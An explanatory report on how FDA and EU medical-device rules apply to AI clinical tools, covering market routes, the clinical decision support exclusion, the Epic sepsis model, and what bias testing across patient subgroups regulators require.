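# AI clinical tools under medical device regulation: what regulators require of bias testing

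## How medical devices are regulated and what bias means in a clinical tool

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, move scans with a probable brain bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue, and measure the heart's pumping function from ultrasound recordings. Legally, these tools are medical devices, like pacemakers and X-ray machines. A medical device is a product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, monitoring or preventing disease. Makers need outside permission before selling all but the simplest devices.

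In the United States that permission comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, counts 1,614 entries after the list's update of 4 September 2026, which covered decisions up to 29 June. Of those entries, 42 date from 2015 or earlier and 335 from 2025. The true number is probably higher, because FDA staff find the devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and the FDA has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a June briefing for the US Congress by the Congressional Research Service, gives a lower figure of about 1,450, which matches the total at the end of 2025.

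Anyone who has to bring an AI clinical tool to patients, or judge whether someone else did so properly, needs to know whether rules made for medical devices fit such tools and what bias testing those rules require. Bias testing here means providing evidence of how well a tool works for different kinds of patient.

Opinion in Washington is divided on whether the FDA's existing powers are enough to regulate AI. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service explains, whereas developers of AI software expect to keep revising it. Congress partly addressed this problem in 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer lists future changes in its application and can later make them without a new one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended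 in 2024 that the FDA specify which legal powers it lacks for AI, while others think the existing powers are flexible enough. Generative AI, which composes new text or images, fits this framework even less well. The FDA appeared to have authorised no generative device by June 2026, and in August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should regulate them.

### Intended use, risk class and continuing duties

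Device regulation starts from intended use, which is what the manufacturer says the product is for, which patients it is for and who will use it. This claim largely determines which tests the product must pass. For example, the FDA does not treat software that finds suspicious spots on a scan as interchangeable with software that scores a spot the radiologist has already marked, because a study that measures detection does not measure diagnosis. Carey reports this position, from an April 2026 decision letter, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

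US law sorts devices into three classes, according to the control needed for what the statute calls "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes these classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice, which apply to every device maker. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device and which can include performance standards or patient registries. A device belongs in class III if the FDA knows too little to write adequate special controls for it and the device supports life, is very important for preventing impairment of health, or carries a potentially unreasonable risk. Most AI-enabled devices so far have been in class II.

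A manufacturer must also run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and producing the device and for handling complaints. After the sale, it must report deaths and serious injuries to which the device may have contributed. The holder of a premarket approval must also file a yearly report. In one approval order, the FDA asks for the number of devices sold, as the denominator for calculating rates of harm.

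Event reporting works better for a pump that stops than for an algorithm that misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients than in another. The clinician may not know at the time that the algorithm has missed a cancer, and no single miss shows the difference between groups.

### Three routes to the US market

A device of a type not on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, automatically starts in class III, whatever its risk. The manufacturer then has three main ways to bring it to market.

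The usual premarket submission is a 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it intends to start selling and argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft, describes the test. First, both devices must have the same intended use. Then they must have the same technological characteristics, or, if the technology differs, the difference must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. If the device passes, the FDA clears it and it joins its predicate's class. Under FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), also a draft, an AI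 product can count as equivalent to a predicate without AI if it passes the same comparison.

Where no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification. The FDA then creates a new device type and, for class II, writes its special controls. Caption Health used this process for software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out at each beat. It applied in September 2022 and received its order in February 2023. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), published in the Federal Register, added the terms to the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. Caption's product can now serve as a predicate, so makers of other products may use the less burdensome 510(k).

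Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence for its own device; a comparison with a predicate is not enough. Few AI products take this route. According to IntuitionLabs, of the 691 devices on the FDA's list in October 2023, 96.7% were cleared through 510(k), 2.9% went through De Novo and 0.4% received premarket approval.

### What a comparison leaves open

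Because most AI tools have gone through the 510(k) pathway, the FDA has usually judged them against another product. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* page equates "substantially equivalent" with "as safe and effective" as a device already on the market. This comparison does not establish how good the older device was, or for whom.

Congress may not have meant regulators to rely so heavily on the comparison. O'Reilly, who helped negotiate the 1976 text, recalls substantial equivalence in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) as a "temporary bridge" between older devices and newer ones. By 2014, about 98% of the devices that needed premarket review took this route, according to Shapiro in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, who defends the comparison as the right approach for most devices. The comparison also has a practical advantage when the risks of a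 device type are familiar, since making every company prove the type's value afresh would cost a great deal and might teach regulators little.

A new device can match its predicate and still perform worse for some patients. Suppose the predicate finds 90% of cancers overall but only 75% in women under 50. A new device with the same two figures has the same gap. If the predicate's maker never measured younger women separately, the reviewer has no earlier figure for them, and a third device may later cite the second as its predicate. Such a weakness can last, as it has in pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen. They tend to read too high in patients with dark skin, and new models reach the market through 510(k). The FDA had not yet completed its updated guidance on pulse oximeters in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next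 year* (Taylor, 2026).

The statute excludes few predicates. A manufacturer may not rely on a device that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. In nonbinding draft guidance from 2023, the FDA also advised manufacturers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or a design-related recall.

Still, a new class II device under 510(k) review must meet the special controls for its type, whatever its predicate did, and reviewers do send submissions back. When the FDA looked at several years of clearances under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, it found that it had put every submission on hold at some stage, in each case partly over test methods or results. Many of the companies already had a similar product on the market. Carey reports that the agency cited this record when it turned down a petition from the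 Australian company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) under certain conditions. A final order of 17 September 2026 confirmed the refusal, as 康 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

The comparison seldom proves that patients fare better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device on the US market up to December 2025. Thirty-four were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde gives the reliance on predicates as one reason these numbers are so low.

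### The European route

In the European Union, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that its product meets the safety and performance requirements of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. No EU agency clears devices as the FDA does. For most products in the lowest risk class, the manufacturer's own declaration is enough. Products in higher classes, which include most diagnostic software, need a certificate from a notified body. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to audit quality systems and examine technical files. If the notified body is satisfied with the file, it issues the certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU.

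The European assessment measures a device against listed requirements, so a manufacturer does not need a predicate. But under strict conditions, the manufacturer can use clinical data from an equivalent device, so gaps in old evidence can carry over to new devices in Europe too.

### Measuring how well a tool works

Each of these routes relies on a few performance measures. In a hypothetical example, a tool that flags patients who may have a disease is tested on 1,000 people.

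| | Tool flags | Tool does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Disease absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Suppose a tool is tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. If it flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool does not flag. If it leaves 810 of the 900 unflagged, its specificity is also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The tool flagged 180 patients and 90 of them have the disease, so its positive predictive value is only 50%.

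Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If the same tool is used on 1,000 people of whom only 20 are ill, it will flag 18 of the ill people and 98 healthy ones, so about 16% of the flags are right. Its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. A flag can therefore be much more likely to be right in one patient group than in another, even when the tool detects disease equally well in both.

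Many tools give a risk as a percentage. For these tools, calibration matters, which is how closely the predicted risks match the rate at which the event occurs. If the invented tool gave all 180 flagged patients a risk of 50%, it would be well calibrated for them. Changing that figure to 80% would overstate their risk without changing any number in the table.

The rows of the table depend on a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. For a suspicious mammogram, that is usually a biopsy. When the FDA rejected the Harrison.ai petition, it pointed out that a physician cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a reference standard, so it did not accept that radiologists would readily notice a failing device in daily use. A reference standard can also be wrong more often for some patients than for others, which makes every measure computed from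 it wrong too.

### AI bias and its sources

AI bias is a systematic tendency to produce wrong results for some patients more than others, caused by the data or by assumptions made in development. "Systematic" means that the errors are not due to chance. Suppose that 10 of the 100 ill patients in the table belong to a minority group, and that the tool finds 6 of them and 84 of the other 90. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it is 60% for the minority group and 93% for the other patients. With only ten patients in the minority group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 26% to 88%. The result is a reason to worry, but it is far too imprecise to show how large the gap is.

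Developers try to prevent such gaps by using representative datasets, in which the patients closely match those on whom clinicians will use the tool. A close match helps, but it does not guarantee enough patients to measure the tool's performance in each group. The test above could match the population perfectly and still include only ten ill people from the minority group.

Unequal performance has at least four sources:

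- **Too few patients from a group.** A model whose training images include little dark skin may learn poorly what a disease looks like there, and a test set with the same shortage will not expose it.
- **Shortcuts from scanner or site.** If the sickest patients in the training data all went through one machine, the model can pick up the machine's traces in the image instead of the disease, and fail at a hospital with different equipment.
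- **A biased outcome label.** Developers who use past spending on care as a stand-in for illness will build a tool that underrates patients who were ill but got little care.
- **Different use by clinicians.** The same flag leads to unequal care if clinicians act on it for some patients and dismiss it for others.

The remedy for bias depends on its cause. Recruiting more patients helps with a shortage but does little about a flawed label, since the new patients' data will contain the same error. Unequal use by clinicians lies partly outside the definition of AI bias because the software may not be the cause, and testing the software alone cannot detect it.

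### Which demands bind

Much of what people in this field call a requirement is guidance. A statute, such as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is legally binding. So is a regulation, which is a rule an agency issues under a statute or, in the EU, a law that applies directly in every member state. Guidance is a regulator's published advice on how to meet the law, and in FDA guidance "should" means recommended, not required. A technical standard is a specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and following one is voluntary unless a law makes it compulsory. For example, the US quality system regulation now incorporates ISO 13485.

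Bias testing appears at both levels. The special controls that the FDA wrote for Caption's type of software are binding, but they cover only that type of device. The test data must be independent of the training data and include enough cases from "important cohorts" for the manufacturer to state performance, with confidence intervals, for each. The examples of these cohorts are other diseases, confounding factors and differences in how the images were made. The Federal Register text includes demographic groups in its examples for describing the training data and in its labelling rules, but not in its examples for the test set.

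The FDA's 2025 draft guidance covers AI-enabled devices more broadly. In it, the FDA encourages manufacturers to gather evidence on whether a device benefits people of different race, ethnicity, sex and age similarly. Every page is marked "Not for Implementation". The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and Taylor reports that the FDA has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version will be guidance, so manufacturers will remain free to satisfy the law in another way. A company that leaves out the recommended subgroup data breaks no law, but it risks a hold if the reviewer thinks the remaining evidence is insufficient for the intended use.

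## Deciding whether an AI tool counts as a medical device

The FDA can ask for subgroup evidence only if a tool is a medical device, and some of the AI software that clinicians use is not one. Usually the maker decides this itself, by comparing its claims for the product with the legal definition, and the FDA never hears of the decision.

Congress narrowed that definition in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists the software that the act excluded, including software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or transferring data. The act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Most of the trouble for AI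 developers has been in working out which decision support software is excluded.

### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision support software from the device definition only if the software meets four criteria. These concern its input, the kind of information it handles, the recommendation it gives, and the clinician's ability to review that recommendation. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria and gives dozens of worked examples. The FDA considers each function of a product separately, so only part of a product may count as a device.

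The input criterion rules out software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an electrocardiograph. The FDA counts a picture as medical if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, whatever the reason it was taken. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single glucose result from the laboratory is acceptable. The FDA admits a continuum between single results and patterns. Vital signs taken at separate appointments generally pass, while hourly readings of blood oxygen and heart rate do not.

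The information the software displays, analyses or prints must be medical information about the patient, or general medical knowledge such as practice guidelines and published trials. By patient information, the FDA means the kind clinicians might share when discussing a case, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the scan itself does not. Well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance, so a genetic variant with no established link to the diagnosis would not qualify.

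The recommendation must go to a health care professional, such as a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or technologist, and must inform that person's judgement without replacing or directing it. A list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, meets this criterion. In the FDA's view, a specific diagnosis or a directive to treat does not.

Finally, the maker must intend for the professional to be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. This is the hardest criterion for many AI models to meet, because the developer may be unable to explain in clinical terms why a model ranked one option first.

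The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory criteria for class III, the highest-risk class. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds that a software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the Secretary can also return it to device regulation after a comment period.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued draft guidance on these criteria in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The final version was stricter than many companies had expected. In *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, McDermott Will & Emery warned clients that many products previously outside the definition would now come under FDA oversight. In February 2023, an industry group petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

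AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* presents former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb's objection that the agency was classifying tools by their analytical sophistication and data sources, although the law's test was their clinical use. According to MedTech Dive, Gottlieb also wrote that many makers of electronic health records had deliberately limited their software to avoid triggering regulation. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from a group that favours lighter regulation, describes developers removing time-sensitive alerts and specific risk percentages for the same reason. If so, some clinicians have been getting vaguer tools because those tools need no FDA review.

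The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The largest change concerns software that gives one recommendation. In 2022 the agency treated a "single, specific, selected output" as the mark of a device, which seemed to oblige developers to offer a list even where only one treatment made sense. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that this wording is gone, though the FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the recommendation criterion. The FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, which means the product is still legally a device but the agency does not plan to enforce the device requirements against it.

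The agency also moved urgency from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion, on the ground that a clinician in a hurry cannot check the software's reasoning. In 2022 it had held that software for time-critical decisions failed the recommendation criterion. A second version, issued on 29 January, removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of recommendations.

The FDA worries about urgency because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA thinks both errors are more likely when there is little time to think, and it also considers the software's level of automation.

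To satisfy the review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell the clinician, in the software or its labelling:

- what the product is for, and for which clinicians and patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- how it reaches its recommendations, what data its developers relied on and how it performed in validation studies;
- what is known and unknown about the patient in question, including missing or unexpected values.

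A proprietary algorithm does not justify leaving these out. Most of the list dates from 2022, but the FDA now emphasizes usability more and advises developers to present the details most relevant to the decision first. Developers may use another method if it achieves the independent review that the statute requires.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Law firms disagree about how much it changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds "major interpretive changes" in the recommendation criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and only chosen not to enforce it in some cases.

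Covington's reading fits the text better. Image analysis and urgent alerts remain devices, and the agency can withdraw its discretion without new legislation. The change still matters to a company whose product names one drug, because the company may now be able to sell that product without a submission. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so it is hard to predict how many products will benefit.

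Some clinicians wanted much more. In *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, Dreyer and Hillis (2026), two physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, complain that Makary promised a more modern framework for AI, but the FDA defended the existing one when a petition challenged it.

### Four tools put through the test

The criteria are easier to follow with particular products in mind. The tools below are hypothetical, but each resembles software that the FDA discusses.

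| Tool | Input | Information | Recommendation | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray detector | Fails | Fails | Fails | Makes no difference | Device |
| Sepsis alert in the health record | Passes if it uses separate readings | Passes | Fails | Fails | Device |
| Guideline-based drug recommender | Passes | Passes | Passes if it gives a list | Passes if the basis is disclosed | Not a device |
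| Chatbot for patients | Depends on what patients enter | Depends on its sources | Fails | Fails | Device, if intended for a medical purpose |

The chest X-ray detector marks possible tumours for a radiologist to check. Analysing an image is enough to make it a device, whatever explanation the labelling gives. The FDA also treats the detection and grading of an abnormality as a specific diagnostic output. A program that used the radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a suggested diagnosis could qualify for enforcement discretion, as long as the radiologist reviewed the draft and the program never analysed the X-ray itself.

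A sepsis alert searches the health record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and notifies a nurse or doctor. If it uses ordinary laboratory results and occasional vital signs, its inputs don't make it a device. It still counts as one because the alarm is a specific output and the decision is urgent. The FDA includes sepsis alerts in its examples of devices.

Other predictions are harder to classify because the FDA has not said how many hours or days make a decision time-critical. A tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can qualify for discretion, as can one that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking and blood tests. But a tool that predicts heart attacks and strokes in the next 24 hours is a device that the FDA intends to regulate. The agency also counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart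 failure as time-critical, though its example gives no time horizon.

**The drug recommender** matches a patient's cholesterol level and demographic details to a guideline and lists suitable drugs, which meets the first three criteria. A recommender that named only one antibiotic because only one was appropriate would fail the recommendation criterion but could qualify for enforcement discretion. Whether a recommender that meets the first three criteria is a device then depends largely on what it shows the doctor. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies is a device because the user can neither read the full reports nor see which studies best match the patient. A similar product for cancer drugs, which provides both, is not a device.

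**The chatbot** tells patients what might be causing their symptoms and what to do about them, so it falls outside the exclusion Congress made for software that supports professionals. A health chatbot is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and software that only encourages healthy habits has its own exclusion. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk patient software under other policies. Covington notes that the January guidance contains nothing new on symptom checkers or health chatbots, and that the FDA planned to revise its policy on mobile medical apps in the 2026 fiscal year.

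### What the exclusion means for bias evidence

If a tool falls outside the definition of a medical device, its maker does not have to give the FDA subgroup evidence. The maker files no submission that a reviewer could put on hold for thin data, and the device rules on quality systems and injury reporting do not apply. The effect is much the same in practice when a tool is a device but the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. Other obligations may remain. *Oversight Beyond the FDA* (Pennic, 2025) reports on a Bipartisan Policy Center study that found a patchwork of federal rules, state laws and voluntary standards. Some federal rules apply to these tools indirectly, through hospitals or the certification of health records.

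Yet subgroup information helps determine whether a tool is excluded. Under the review criterion, the FDA advises developers to describe their data well enough for a clinician to judge whether it represents local patients, and mentions sex, ethnicity, disease conditions and collection sites. It also advises them to describe their validation results well enough to show which groups have untested or widely varying performance. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and it counts as a device partly because the clinician cannot see how those cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity.

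So a tool that was never tested in a particular group may stay outside device regulation if its developer says so, whereas hiding the make-up of the data may make the tool a device. The developer has to be open about the testing, but does not have to show that the tool performs equally well across groups. Nobody else checks the disclosure before sale, because the developer alone judges whether it is good enough. A hospital buying such a tool therefore has to ask for the subgroup results itself, and should not assume that they exist.

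### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known clinical AI tool to spread without FDA review is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic gave its customers figures of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model's area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays, but only about one alert in eight was right, and it missed 67% of the 2,552 stays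 in which the patient had sepsis.

Michigan is a single health system, and the model may have worked better elsewhere. But the hospitals that used it had no FDA summary to check Epic's figures against, either overall or for particular groups of patients. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported that researchers at the University of California San Diego later cited the model's 67% miss rate in arguing that AI tools should be shown to improve patient outcomes before hospitals adopt them widely.

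UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes an unnamed sepsis model that relied on orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order as a clue can look accurate in a retrospective test without giving the doctor new information. It may also do worse for the patients who most need an alert, those whose doctors are slow to suspect sepsis.

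In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the role of antibiotic orders and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The FDA finalised its 2022 guidance after the scrutiny of Epic's tool, according to MedTech Dive, and it kept sepsis alerts on its list of devices in 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it gives developers starting on such a product today clear notice that the FDA expects to regulate it.

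### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

A hospital that retrains a vendor's model on its own patients' data acts partly as a developer, and some hospitals build models from scratch. Device law was written with companies that sell products in mind, and it is unclear how far it applies to hospitals that don't sell their models.

Under its policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they make software solely for their own professional practice and do not promote it to others. A health system that runs a model across a dozen hospitals fits that exception less easily. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) compares such software with other things that providers make or alter, such as laboratory tests, reprocessed single-use devices and compounded drugs. The FDA regulates hospitals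 that reprocess single-use devices as manufacturers, but it largely left laboratories' own tests alone for decades, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down its attempt to regulate them.

In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, Gottlieb proposed that Congress write a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these models are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. University of California Health, which runs six academic health centres, had made a related request in February. In *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026), it asked the federal health department for sandboxes, in which a regulator lets organisations try out a product under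 supervision and with some rules relaxed.

A good argument for treating these centres differently is that they can test a model on their own patients, compare its predictions with those patients' outcomes, and correct it without waiting for a vendor. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals cannot do this as easily for each one.

But when a model misses a patient, the harm is the same whether a hospital or a company built it. Before Gottlieb's article appeared, the health AI leaders at UC San Diego had asked, in their response to the White House, for one approach to AI tools regardless of who develops them. The boundary between hospital-built and commercial tools would also be hard to enforce. Athni's *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI* describes centres moving from buying commercial products to developing them jointly with technology companies.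 Unless Congress decided how much of the work the hospital had to do, a company might use such a partnership to put its product on the lighter track.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, also finds that the capacity to oversee AI is concentrated in a small number of well-resourced institutions. A framework limited to academic centres would suit those institutions but do little for community hospitals, which may treat quite different patients. In a discussion published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman instead proposes centralising oversight in the federal health department, where an Office of Clinical AI Oversight would have the power to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard.

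A hospital working alone would also struggle to test subgroups. If it sees only 25 cases of sepsis a year in patients from a minority group, it would need several years of data, or help from other hospitals, to tell a serious performance gap from chance. Any separate framework would need to specify who supplies that evidence.

### The European classification

The European Union has no counterpart to the American review criterion, so software that gives recommendations about individual patients can be a device even if the doctor can check every step. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation then determines its risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa, or in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, or in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software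 that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. A drug recommender that the FDA does not regulate as a device would therefore usually need a notified body's certificate in Europe. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the regulation that would rewrite Rule 11 to tie the class more closely to the seriousness of the patient's situation, which would let more low-risk software into class I.

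## Showing the US Food and Drug Administration how a device performs across patient groups

The FDA's fullest advice on what evidence manufacturers should send for AI software that counts as a device is the draft guidance it issued on 7 January 2025, which applies to 510(k) notifications, De Novo requests and premarket approval applications. In it, the FDA explains how bias can enter at each stage of development and which details would help a reviewer find it. The agency also encourages companies to discuss their plans with its staff before they submit, because gathering more data is hard once the main study is over.

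### Collecting the data and setting some aside

AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training. The FDA uses it to mean testing whether the finished device meets the requirements of its intended use, and advises manufacturers to use it that way in submissions.

The manufacturer should name the hospitals that supplied the training and test data, give the collection dates and number of patients for each dataset, and describe the data's limitations. It should also explain how it tried to make enrolment more diverse. If it used synthetic data, which are computer-generated to resemble real patients' records, it should explain how it made them and why they suit the purpose.

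Developers may clean the training data by removing duplicate or incomplete records. The FDA wants them to clean the test data much less, because it should resemble the data the device will process in a clinic. If a company removed every blurred scan from the test data, the results would exclude patients who are hard to scan.

A device's own quality check can make it appear more accurate than it is. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps that diagnose skin disease with the same model. App A appears more accurate than app B because it rejects more photos as poor quality, and many of those are good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report the share of rejected cases and recalculate accuracy as if the model had got all of them wrong. It does not extend this advice to subgroups, but manufacturers would do well to report both figures for each subgroup. If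 an app rejected photos of dark skin more often, its sensitivity in the remaining photos could look equal across skin tones while many patients with dark skin got no diagnosis.

When clinicians supply the reference standard, the manufacturer should report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they could see, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgements varied.

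Developers should not have access to the test data while they build the model, and the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Using different sites helps expose shortcuts. In one of the FDA's examples, the images of melanoma, a skin cancer, contain a ruler, so the model can learn to rely on the ruler. Test images from the same clinic would contain the same rulers, and the model would pass. Such shortcuts can also produce performance gaps between demographic groups, especially when the groups tend to go to different hospitals.

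### Showing that the patients are representative

The manufacturer should explain how its datasets match the intended patients. The FDA wants to know the patients' disease severity, disease subtypes, other illnesses, sex, age, race, ethnicity, height and weight, as well as the equipment and sites the data came from.

The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate. As an example, not a minimum, it suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems "may be appropriate" for the clinical test. Three big teaching hospitals in different states would fit that description, though the FDA says a mix of academic and community hospitals may give a more representative sample. A company that uses foreign data should compare the patients and medical practice with those in the United States, and the FDA may expect a higher share of US data for AI than for other devices.

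Stored scans often come without a record of race or ethnicity. The FDA accepts this, but it wants the manufacturer to explain why the information is missing, why the evidence is good enough without it, and how the company has controlled the risk of not having demographic results. The draft gives no example of an explanation that would be too weak, so much depends on the reviewer's judgement. Even complete records can mislead because, as the FDA points out, one organisation may use the heading "sex" for sex at birth and another for the sex that patients report.

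### The subgroup plan and the rule on statistical power

The manufacturer should write its subgroup plan before it runs the test. Otherwise it could report only the groups in which the device did well. The FDA's list of subgroups generally includes sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera, as well as the user's skill and the device's settings where they matter. If a hospital can choose the threshold for an alert, the labelling should give the subgroup results at each threshold.

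For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the tool. Subgroup results from such a study are more informative than those from the software alone because they also reflect how clinicians respond to its output.

The number of patients needed in each subgroup depends on what the manufacturer claims. If it makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, for example that the tool detects 90% of cancers in women under 50, the FDA recommends a statistically significant result and enough patients to give the study adequate power. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the manufacturer makes no such claim, the study does not need adequate power for that subgroup, but the manufacturer should try to include "reasonable numbers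 of patients" so that the results have some meaning. The FDA does not define a reasonable number, although it proposed minimum numbers for skin tone in a separate draft on pulse oximeters.

The draft ends with a fictitious 510(k) summary that shows the effect of this rule. The product is software that screens for "Disease X" using an electrocardiogram. The manufacturer tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems, a fifth of whom had the disease. To succeed, the software needed a sensitivity with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was at least 75%. Its sensitivity was 84%, with an interval from 82.9% to 85%. The table gives the results by race. The patient numbers are calculated from the percentages in the example, and the number with the disease is calculated on the assumption that it is equally common in every group.

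| Group | Patients tested | With Disease X | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% |
| Asian | 1,575 | 315 | 83.9% |
| Two or more races | 750 | 150 | 84.1% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 81.6% |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 83.6% |

The sensitivities look similar across groups. The FDA tells manufacturers to report confidence intervals for each group, but left them blank here because the data are invented. With 65 ill patients, the interval for American Indians and Alaska Natives would run from roughly 70% to 90%. The interval for Pacific Islanders, with 15 ill patients, would run from about 59% to 95%. Both intervals start below the software's 75% target, but under the draft this does not count as a failure because the target applied to all patients together.

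A manufacturer can get its device authorised for all adults without showing that it works well in each group of adults. It also has a reason to avoid making claims about small groups, because a claim would require it to run a larger study.

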